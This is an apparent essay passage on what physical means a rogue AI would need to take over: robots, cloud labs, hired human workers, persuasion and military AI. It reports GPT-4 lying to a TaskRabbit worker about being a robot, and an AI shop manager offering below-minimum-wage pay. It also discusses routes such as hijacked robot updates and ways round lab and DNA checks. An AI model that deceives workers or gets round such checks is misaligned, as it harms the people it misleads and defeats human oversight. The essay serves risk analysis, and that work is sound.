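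Other readers suggested that robots could use other sensors in place of touch, such as infrared, ultrasound or devices that measure acceleration. Brooks said he did not object to this, because he was criticizing the plan to rely on ordinary cameras. This concedes a lot, because if a few more sensors would solve the problem, it is an engineering delay rather than a barrier. One reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she could not do most factory jobs, or reach into a bag without looking and pull out the right object.

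The bag example supports Brooks better than the match example, because many repairs involve reaching behind a panel or into a machine, out of any camera's view, and people do them by feel. Brooks seems to have been wrong about a growing number of visible tasks, but he may be right about much of the work that keeps other machines running.

Better software will not make robot hands stronger, either. Inference Magazine quotes figures that an average man can lift at least 40 kilograms with both hands, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms and a well-known commercial hand only 4. It also mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94. Research groups are working on artificial skin and muscles. AI can suggest which designs to try, but the groups still have to build each one and test how long it lasts, which can mean waiting while a finger bends a million times.

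Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. He predicts that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoid, but many will have wheels, simple grippers and sensors that no human has. That would be bad for some of today's companies, but it shouldn't much reassure anyone worried about AI takeover, because a robot doesn't need five fingers or two legs to be useful to a rogue AI.

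### How many robots there are

The number of industrial robots in use worldwide rose from about 1.6 million in 2015 to almost 4.7 million at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Factories installed 542,000 in 2024, more than half of them in China. There is still only about one robot for every 800 workers, and most are arms bolted to a factory floor. An AI that took control of a welding arm could only weld what someone placed in front of it.

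Humanoids are the robots most likely to do varied work in places built for people, but there are far fewer of them than other robots. The research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, and its competitor IDC estimated about 18,000. Chinese companies made most of them. Many went to universities, entertainers and centers that record training data, so the number doing paid manual work was smaller.

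Humanoid robots have become much cheaper. The Atlas robots that several teams used in the 2015 contest reportedly cost about $2 million each. Unitree launched the G1 in 2024 at $16,000 and a smaller model, the R1, in 2025 at $5,900. At those prices, cost no longer limits the number of robots. But the cheapest models are small and not very strong, and a robot that can carry heavy parts through a shift costs considerably more.

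Battery life is still a serious limit. Unitree says the G1 runs for about two hours on a charge and the R1 for about one. Apptronik advertised four hours per battery pack for its first Apollo. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid that changes its own battery, which removes one reason to keep a person nearby, as long as the charging station has power.

Manufacturers of factory robot arms often quote tens of thousands of hours between failures. Humanoid companies seldom publish a comparable number, probably because it would be lower. Figure released some reliability information in November 2025, after its robots had spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours of operation, which is less time than a full-time employee would have worked over the same period. The forearm was the part that failed most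 often.

Robots therefore depend on human technicians for now, as well as on chargers and spare parts. A self-sufficient AI would need far more robots than exist today, and they would have to maintain each other. In a takeover that leaves people alive, a rogue AI could make do with fewer, but several thousand humanoids spread across universities and trade shows would not add much to its power. People would also find them fairly easy to stop, since their batteries run out within hours. As for Schmidt's question about noticing, people can easily see a robot in the same room.

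### A software update away

The numbers will not stay this low if the robots become useful. Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, considered this future in another paper four months later. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from working for an adversary, which could be a government, criminal group or rogue AI. The paper defines robots broadly enough to include self-driving cars, drones and household machines.

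The warning follows from the same feature that makes robot foundation models attractive, which is that a manufacturer can give every robot a new skill overnight. The manufacturer, or anyone who gains control of its update system, can also change whom every robot obeys. Nobody would have to build a robot army, because customers would already have bought the robots. This is the most literal version of Karnofsky's reply to the skeptics.

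Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and consider existing security practices good enough for many machines if people apply them. They worry about robots that combine free movement, skillful hands, and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI. Such a robot could keep working after somebody cut its connection, unlike one that relies on a model in a data center, so its onboard computing power matters more than its appearance.

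Their first proposal is to design robots for safety and security from the start. A robot that malfunctions should go to a safe place and stop. It should accept wireless commands only from authorized controllers, and its owner should be able to shut it down remotely. Software updates should arrive only by cable, while the robot is resting at an approved charging station.

Updating robots by cable need not be very inconvenient, since a robot with a two-hour battery recharges several times a day and could still receive urgent security fixes quickly. Cable updates would make it much harder for an intruder to take over a robot while it is working. They would not help if the intruder had already corrupted the update at the manufacturer, because the robot would receive the corrupted version by cable.

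The second proposal is to prefer specialized machines. Vermeer and colleagues borrow a rule from computer security, that a system should have only the functions it needs. A robot that doesn't have to pick things up should not have hands, and one that works around frail people should not be strong. They observe that a hijacked Roomba can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. Brooks also expects specialized designs to win, though for different reasons. The humanoid companies are betting that a single general-purpose body will be cheaper to make and sell than hundreds of specialized ones.

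For the riskiest combinations, they suggest laws that would keep robots out of the most sensitive sites, forbid civilians to own armed general-purpose robots, and bar general-purpose AI from the software that directly controls mobile robots. A year later, the last of these already looks difficult, because the two best robot controllers in Playground's ranking are general-purpose language models. A country that adopted the rule would be giving up the best software available.

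Software can become harder to trick. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, it also published a test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for the planning model the company had released for robots in July. This protects against malicious users, but not against someone who replaces the model or a model that is itself dangerous.

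Vermeer and colleagues at RAND admit that a country would regret nearly all restrictions on these robots, if not all, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it worth buying. Inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines, and a manufacturer could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. If restrictions caused American companies to fall behind, more of the robots in American homes and factories would come from China, which they regard as a security risk in itself. They still argue for acting now, mainly because humanoids number only in the tens of thousands and their design can still be changed cheaply. Connected industrial equipment spread for decades before anyone took its security seriously, and its owners are still dealing with the consequences.

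## Laboratories that can be run remotely

Customers of a cloud lab order experiments and follow them over the internet, while automated instruments do most of the handling. The lab's owner arranges the whole building around the machines, so they don't have to cope with spaces designed for people, as a humanoid robot does. The Scientist's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science* lists the main parts as instruments, robots, a stock of chemicals and other supplies, and the software that coordinates them.

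An AI planning a takeover might need a laboratory because nobody can work out by thought alone which of a thousand candidate molecules will do a job; someone has to test them. This applies to medicines and battery materials as well as to the engineered diseases that RAND considered a plausible extinction threat. A cloud lab would let someone like Szilard, who had an idea but no equipment, test it without hiring anyone, though testing an idea takes far less equipment than making a product from it.

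### How a cloud lab handles an order

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes orders for cheaper recipes for a harmless protein that glows green, placed with a Boston laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

The customer sends a file listing what should go into each of the 384 tiny wells on a plastic plate. Software checks that the lab stocks every ingredient, the amounts fit in the wells, and the design includes control samples for comparison. It rejects a faulty design before any machine moves. A second program turns an acceptable design into instructions for the instruments.

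People then prepare the chemicals and load them into the system along with the empty plates. Each instrument has its own cart and a robotic arm that moves plates in and out, and a track carries the plates from cart to cart. Some machines fill the wells, another keeps the plate warm for most of a day, and another measures how brightly each well glows, which shows how much protein formed in it. The customer receives the measurements as a data file, and staff unload the system.

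A customer in another country can therefore run the experiment without touching anything, but the lab still needs staff on site. Ginkgo's employees had also written all the machine programs beforehand, so anyone who wanted a kind of experiment they hadn't programmed would need their help first.

### A small industry

Brian Frezza and D. J. Kleinbaum, who founded a drug company in California, struggled more with their equipment than with their experiments, according to Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science*. They began writing experiments as computer code so that a machine could repeat each one exactly, and Emerald Cloud Lab grew out of that work. By the mid-2010s, Emerald and a competitor, Transcriptic, were taking orders from outside customers. *The Intelligent and Connected Bio-Labs of the Future* (Dunlap and Pauwels, 2017) says that scientists could already run a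 growing number of research tasks remotely "with a few clicks of the mouse".

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported that cloud labs charged about half as much as conventional contract laboratories, and that the average experiment at Emerald cost only $25. Most customers of Transcriptic and of Synthace, another automation company, were large drug makers, but both companies said they were gradually expanding to smaller ones. *Cloud labs and remote research aren't the future of science* (Ireland, 2022) described Emerald and Strateos (formerly Transcriptic) as the first labs that, in theory, gave anyone with a laptop and a credit card full access.

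Outside scientists can still use only a handful of cloud labs, according to *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 essay by a biosecurity researcher. The essay was a response to the writer Rob Reid, who had said on a podcast that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud labs. The main ones open to outsiders were Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo, which had only just launched its service. Strateos was shifting from running experiments in its own buildings to installing its software in customers' laboratories. *Documenting Cloud Labs*, a RAND survey by Lee, Persaud and colleagues (2025), had found 15 cloud lab organizations worldwide, but the biosecurity researcher thinks most of them are private facilities that a start-up or university scientist could not use.

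Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, enough to buy 10,000 experiments at the 2019 price. Each company also has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff have to help new customers adapt their procedures to the machines. This arrangement suits a drug company that wants to repeat one procedure thousands of times. According to the essay, a cloud lab is probably more trouble than it is worth for a scientist with a few unusual experiments.

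The number of services for hire has therefore barely changed in a decade, while the number of industrial robots has almost tripled. But the count of services leaves out laboratories that organizations keep for themselves, whose connected equipment an AI might also operate. In late 2023, Carnegie Mellon University was about to open its own cloud lab (Sheedy, *Experts in Automated Science Convene at CMU*). AI companies have started to build laboratories too. Anthropic opened one for biology in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*).

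### Experiments that AI has designed

In December 2023, Daniil Boiko, Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* in *Nature*. They had built a system called Coscientist by connecting OpenAI's GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a small robot that moves liquids. They asked it in ordinary language to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms. Coscientist looked up suitable conditions, calculated the amounts and wrote the robot's program. It got one command wrong and corrected the error after consulting the manual. Both reactions worked. People chose the task and moved the plates by hand, but they made none of the decisions in between.

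Those were textbook reactions on a single small robot. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* announced the much larger project at Ginkgo. Cell-free synthesis makes a protein using the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living bacteria. The mixture has many possible ingredients, and other researchers had already worked hard to make it cheaper. GPT-5 designed a batch of plates, received the measurements, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next batch.

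In six months the lab tested 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The best one produced the glowing protein for $422 a gram and yielded 27 percent more of it than the best published recipe, which cost $698 a gram. Of the 480 plates in the six main rounds, only two had fundamental design errors. On one of them, a unit conversion error meant that every well contained only two sugars and produced no protein.

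People contributed more to this than the word "autonomous" suggests. They adjusted the stock solutions so the machines could dispense them accurately, bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and improved both the DNA and the bacterial extract. Before the fourth round, they also gave the model internet access and the paper containing the record recipe. Results improved sharply in that round, but because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, it produced easily visible amounts of only six.

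The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable and the limitations significant, which seems fair. Each reaction was a small drop, and together they would have filled about three liters. A lab like this can find a recipe very quickly, but making the product in quantity requires a factory.

AI agents have since taken over more of the checking. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published in October, describes agents that design molecules, test them using laboratory robots and use the results to improve the next batch. The agents found molecules that bind tightly to cancer targets. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) explains in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that the software keeps a live digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in each well. Before each step, it checks that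 the robot won't hit anything or draw up air. In a search for molecules that attach to myoglobin, a muscle protein, the system seemed to have found a better one until control samples showed that the molecule did not really recognize myoglobin. The system changed its design rules, and the next batch did better. Scientists still reviewed the sequences, checked the plans and supervised the robots.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes a similar case in physics. Agents chose a research question about quantum spins in diamond, worked out a prediction and tested it. The first results agreed with the prediction, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had been drifting. The agents treated the result as inconclusive and changed the measurement procedure without relaxing their standard of proof. The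 second experiment supported the prediction. Experiments like this suit an AI particularly well because, once the diamond is in place, the AI can do most of the remaining work by sending electronic commands.

Rejecting a welcome but false result is arguably a better sign of scientific ability than finding a cheap recipe, since AI systems have often drawn conclusions that their evidence did not support. But researchers chose to describe these two successes, so they do not show how often such agents accept false results.

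Connecting an AI to laboratory equipment is also becoming easier. Most instruments do not communicate with each other, so specialists typically need weeks or months to link them. In August, Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduced a shared specification that the company says reduces this work to hours or minutes. It works with any AI model and any device that has a programmable interface. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies have access so far, but Anthropic intends to make the standard open source after working out safety tests with them. If the standard spreads, it could remove much of the setup work that has kept cloud labs small. It would also leave many more laboratories with equipment that, like the solar inverters, is easy to operate remotely for whoever controls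 the software.

### What still goes wrong at the bench

Laboratory automation is decades old, and people have overestimated it before. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) describes a machine from 1957 that let one technician run 60 blood tests an hour. By the 1990s, drug companies were screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. But all these machines repeated fixed sequences, like older factory arms, so a stuck cap or a misplaced tube could stop them.

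Scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instruments, and only a few hundred have automated versions. Michelle Lee, who runs the laboratory robotics company Medra, told Nautilus that an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and an ordinary one $2,000, though they differ mainly in software. If the $2,000 model has no programmable interface, an AI can't operate it through a shared control standard, and a person still has to press its buttons.

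Medra therefore wants ordinary robot arms to use the cheap instruments, and scientists to correct the arms as they would a new assistant. Michelle Lee expects to switch to humanoids in three years. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, called that "science fiction" because laboratory work involves so many delicate objects. Lee then said that full human dexterity was more like five to ten years away. Both spoke before the autumn's advances in robot software and might give shorter estimates now.

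Another difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. A Harvard student who has operated on the brains of hundreds of mice told the magazine that she goes "based on vibes" and struggles to explain to a trainee how she finds the right spot. A model trained on every published paper would still lack this knowledge. It might learn from recordings of her work, but somebody would have to make them.

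The A-Lab at Berkeley can do much of its work without people, but it needs them when something goes wrong. Its robots make and test battery materials overnight, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. An AI could presumably learn to do this, but somebody has to come in to fix any fault that the robots can't reach.

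The A-Lab's conclusions have also been disputed. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. An AI that relied on results like these would waste its next experiments following up mistakes.

According to *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, visitors to biology labs are sure to see robots standing unused. One reason is that someone has to translate a procedure written for people into instructions for a particular machine. A commenter on the essay expected AI coding tools to make simple translations of this kind much cheaper by the end of 2026, which seems likely given how well current models write software.

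Better software helps less when the experiment itself is slow. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) gave AI agents one simulated year to find the best way to run a four-compartment greenhouse. They could not undo a bad decision or start again. Across 48 sites, three low-cost language models did about as well as a standard grower's settings and clearly worse than Bayesian optimization, an established statistical method for choosing the next experiment. The agents planted everything in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season affected what they planted.

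Smith and colleagues do not report how such a statistical method would have done at Ginkgo. Stronger models might plan better, but even Karnofsky's several hundred million copies, which could read every paper on greenhouses in an afternoon, would have to wait for the plants to grow.

### Whether AI helps beginners

An AI without suitable machines might instead talk untrained people through the lab work. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

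Many of the tests behind such worries consist of written questions, which don't measure whether a model can get a beginner through an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized trial of whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. Novices with access to AI were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks than those without it, but they got further through the steps.

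Very few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best. The result is a good reason not to treat high scores on written tests as proof of practical help, but it is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a late-2026 model. The trial did not cover trained laboratory staff, who would need much less help.

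### Checks on customers and DNA orders

A cloud lab can refuse an order. New customers have to explain their procedure and its purpose to the company's staff. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* recommends that labs also verify customers' identities and screen the procedures and any DNA involved. It points out that staff have a personal interest in these checks because they walk around among the machines.

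These checks are meant for human criminals and careless scientists, but they would also hinder a rogue AI. It has no employer, address or record of earlier research, and it would have to keep up a convincing story through weeks of conversation with people who know the subject. That protection depends partly on cloud labs staying as inconvenient as they are now. A company that let customers sign up and start within minutes would need automatic checks good enough to replace those conversations. An AI that a laboratory's owner had put in charge would bypass customer checks, leaving only the owner's supervision to restrain it.

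Companies that make synthetic DNA provide a second check. Scientists order DNA as a sequence of letters, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Companies that screen their orders first compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and confirm that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Staff review anything doubtful. Nobody can use a sequence until someone makes the molecule, so this check applies however the sequence was designed, including by an AI.

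For years American companies voluntarily screened orders for synthetic nucleic acids. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how presidents of both parties and then Congress took up the subject. Both parties see screening as a matter of national security, and the industry supports written requirements, which Hopkins considers a rare combination. A Newsroom America news summary of November 23, 2026, lists a new federal screening policy, which covers federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the system workable in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It urges Congress to extend screening to everyone else and says a suitable law has already been drafted.

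The British government published voluntary screening guidance for companies and their customers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty throughout the EU, but it will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Hopkins expects American rules to have some effect abroad in the meantime, because foreign companies would have to meet them to sell to American customers. Any such rule needs a way to measure whether a company's screening works. NIST, the US standards agency, has a program on this, which it describes in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, and Hopkins wants lawmakers to build on the program's benchmarks.

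Cloud labs also fit poorly under export controls, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). Governments wrote those rules largely for equipment and materials that cross a border, but a cloud lab's machines stay in place while the customer receives data.

Developers can restrict the models as well. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an early step in developing drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the company does not give the general public access to protein design and other research biology abilities in its most capable model. Like the safeguards against hacking, this restriction limits customers more than it would limit a rogue model. A rogue model would still have to get past the laboratories' own checks and the people who load the machines.

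## Getting people to do the physical work

The staff who load a cloud lab's machines do physical work for customers they may never meet. An AI that can get people to work for it this way needs robots less. RAND's list of requirements includes persuading people to help, but an AI could also pay strangers for separate jobs, or manage the employees of a business whose owner has put it in charge. These people might not know they were working for an AI or what the work was for.

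Online markets for hiring strangers are older than the public argument about AI takeover. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, where people do small computer tasks for small payments. TaskRabbit, where customers hire help with errands and furniture, followed in 2008. But no AI in 2015 could have written a sensible job advertisement, answered an applicant's questions and checked the finished work.

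### The TaskRabbit test

OpenAI disclosed in March 2023 that GPT-4, in a test run by ARC Evals (now METR), had hired a TaskRabbit worker and told the worker that it was not a robot. The story spread widely, mostly without the details that ARC Evals later supplied in *The TaskRabbit example*.

The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire somebody to open an account on a website protected by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and made allowances when they were unclear. The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who soon opened the account.

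When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to give it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker could solve it. The worker solved it, then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. The model said it had poor eyesight. It then rated and tipped the worker, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it returned to the website, and the researcher stopped there.

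The famous test therefore failed, and the most quoted part of it happened only because a person helped the model. ARC Evals allowed this help because it wanted to see what abilities might be just beyond the models of the time. Models can now use a browser themselves, so much of that help would be unnecessary today. The worker's behavior is probably more informative than the model's lie. The worker suspected that the customer was a robot but did the job anyway, presumably because it was small, paid and apparently harmless.

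### A marketplace for AI customers

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is a marketplace where AI agents can hire people directly. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events as examples of the work. An agent can search for people by skill, location and price, or post a task and wait for applications. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) reports the company's count of more than 776,000 people signed up by July. That figure overstates how many people want the work, since it includes a lawyer writing for JURIST who joined mostly out of curiosity.

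There is much less work than the number of sign-ups suggests. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings that were public on February 20, which had attracted almost 51,000 applications. Only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the job. One of the researchers did a small task as a test and never received an acceptance or any money. A reporter describes the same experience in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

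The site had grown by the end of May, when *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 980 listings there and one across two competing sites. Customers had already canceled more than half of the 981. Removing advertisements and other clutter left 779 real tasks, about half of which involved doing something in the physical world. Only 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from 20 account names.

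RentAHuman's public listings don't reliably show which jobs people finished or were paid for, so nobody outside the company knows how much work AI agents have bought. Its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. The site seems to have plenty of applicants but too few AI agents with money to spend. A rogue AI with money would therefore have little trouble finding people for simple jobs.

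Most of the checks protect the customer. Workers must prove they did the job, for example with photographs, before being paid through a crypto wallet, the payment company Stripe or site credit, according to heise online's *Rent a human*. YeckehZaare found that workers were also asked for proof of identity in 31 percent of the tasks. Workers learn much less about the customer. In February, all 99 listings that had arrived through channels meant for software were labeled "human".

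Mehta and Deshkumar tested a few simple rules for spotting suspicious requests, such as those involving account fraud. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm, and they wrote that the site had no such defenses at the time. Like a cloud lab, a marketplace could verify its customers and screen their requests without new technology.

### Shops with an AI in charge

Managing people is harder than paying someone to run one errand, because a manager has to remember last week's orders and deal with the same employees every day. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and it could hire Andon Labs' staff by the hour to restock the fridge.

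Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude lost money running a small shop. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15. It once announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The second phase used newer models with better tools and required them to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). People still approved the purchases, carried the goods and stepped in when customers tricked the models. When an employee reported shoplifting, the model tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's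 AI-run Store* (2026) says a version at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away all its stock.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with human employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI called Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. In April it opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an AI based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Fortune (2026) reported that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without help.

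Neither business has done well. After about a month, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of that spending went on setup, but the café did not recover. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days and that running the AI often cost at least as much as the café took in. The San Francisco shop had not made a profit by August either.

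Many of the mistakes came from poor memory. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and an Andon Labs employee explained that the AI forgets old orders once they no longer fit in the text it can process. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

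Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). A co-founder said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

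These results are weak evidence of what the newest models could do, because the models in charge are older and developers are working hard to improve memory. Plenty of cafés run by people also lose money. A rogue AI with another source of income could run a business at a loss, as long as people kept turning up to work for it.

The experiments succeeded in that respect, but the AI had a lot of human backing. Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease, formally employs the staff and guarantees their wages. The workers take instructions from software because a real company backs it, and they would have good reason to stop if the company told them to. They have also been quick to notice when an instruction makes no sense, which helps protect any business run by an AI.

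### Changing minds and getting people to act

An AI might persuade people to give it help that it could not buy. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated material can be as effective as human-written material in experiments on influence. In the largest of these experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain each talk to one of 19 AI models. The conversations covered 707 political questions. The setup tuned hardest for persuasion moved people's opinions by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

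Opinions about candidates were harder to change. In a study that *Nature* published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that favored one side in the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to a model supporting Kamala Harris moved about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters moved about 10 points.

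These are large effects for one short conversation, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study and only had to answer questions afterward. Someone who moves 16 points toward a policy may still never write a letter about it, and helping with a risky project for months takes far more commitment than writing a letter. The models also persuaded people mainly by giving them information and arguments, and good arguments are easier to find for a change in housing policy than for helping a machine take power.

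However, we can learn little from averages about the most easily persuaded people. Cult leaders and extremist groups find followers even though they repel nearly everyone, and an AI can talk to far more people than any cult leader. This is a weakness in Lee's argument that software could hardly inspire the loyalty a conspiracy needs. But if an AI approached a million people to find a hundred followers, any of the others could report it.

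### Why large secret projects are harder

Someone paid $25 to deliver a parcel has no reason to refuse or to call the police. A project is much harder to keep going if it needs many people, over a long time, for a purpose that most of them would oppose. If each helper independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance that nobody reports it is 90 percent with ten helpers, 37 percent with 100, and less than 1 in 20,000 with 1,000.

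The calculation assumes that the helpers understand what they are part of. Lee used the Manhattan Project to show how many people a superweapon takes, but most of its workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, so the purpose of a huge project can stay hidden from its own workforce. The project had the authority of a government at war, though, with guarded sites, censorship and the power to punish anyone who talked, and Soviet spies still got into it. A rogue AI would have nothing similar unless it already controlled a government or a very large company, where employees (or soldiers, if it could forge their orders) might obey it out of habit.

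Without that authority, an AI would face the curious officials and workers Lee described, as well as suppliers who want to know who is buying and banks that look for unusual payments. All of them could notice something wrong without suspecting an AI. These checks fail often enough for organized crime to survive, so they are better at keeping a secret project small than at preventing it.

An AI that no longer needed secrecy would still have to keep its workers. In their 2026 exchange, Cotra and Lee discussed an AI that directs unskilled people through head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but he doubted that people would put up with it. Cotra had suggested that a thousand people might be enough if machines did most of the work. Lee thought such a society would need tens of millions, because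 the jobs machines can't finish are scattered across the world.

Lee may underestimate what people will do for a wage, since delivery drivers already follow an app's directions all day. However, the drivers can quit, and they have sometimes gone on strike against the companies behind the apps. If Lee is right that an AI would need tens of millions of people, it would have to keep most of them willing to work or find a way to force them.

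## Access to weapons

An AI would need weapons to force people to work for it or to resist an army ordered to stop it. Around 2015, almost every weapon needed a person to aim and fire it, so a rogue AI would have had to win over soldiers. Armed forces have since brought AI into much of their work, though they have handed over some tasks far more readily than others.

### Four kinds of military AI

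People use "military AI" for four things that have very different implications for a takeover. Some systems analyze intelligence, for example by finding vehicles in satellite pictures. Others recommend targets and leave the decision to an officer. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them. Finally, an AI could have authority over forces, deciding what whole units do, as a general does now.

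| | Around 2015 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing intelligence | Mostly people watching video and reading reports | Common in the US armed forces, partly with general-purpose models |
| Recommending targets | Mostly manual work, fewer than 100 targets a day | Up to 5,000 targets a day, with people approving strikes |
| Attacking without further human action | Homing torpedoes, ships' anti-missile guns and a few similar weapons | The same, plus experimental drones that find targets on land |
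| Authority over forces | No known case | No known case |

Autonomous weapons predate the debate about them. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, of a Cambridge University center that studies catastrophic risks, point out that homing torpedoes were already in use in the Second World War. For years, dozens of countries have defended their warships with automatic guns that shoot down missiles. These weapons work because their surroundings are simple. Very little else flies toward a warship as fast as a missile, so the gun needs little ability to distinguish between objects. A weapon on land may have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or a working tank from a wrecked one, and no machine could do that reliably in 2015.

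Many people expected this to change. The Pentagon made AI and autonomy the focus of its Third Offset Strategy in 2014, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2020). In July 2015, Musk, Hawking and more than a thousand AI researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, which they thought would be feasible within years rather than decades.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The American system Maven analyzes intelligence and helps pick targets. The Pentagon began the project in 2017, and the software company Palantir supplies the current version. Maven has mainly used computer vision to find particular kinds of objects in images, but it now includes general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude.

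*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Jake Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an official at the US agency that handles satellite imagery as saying that staff once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. According to the official, computer vision raised the number to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000.

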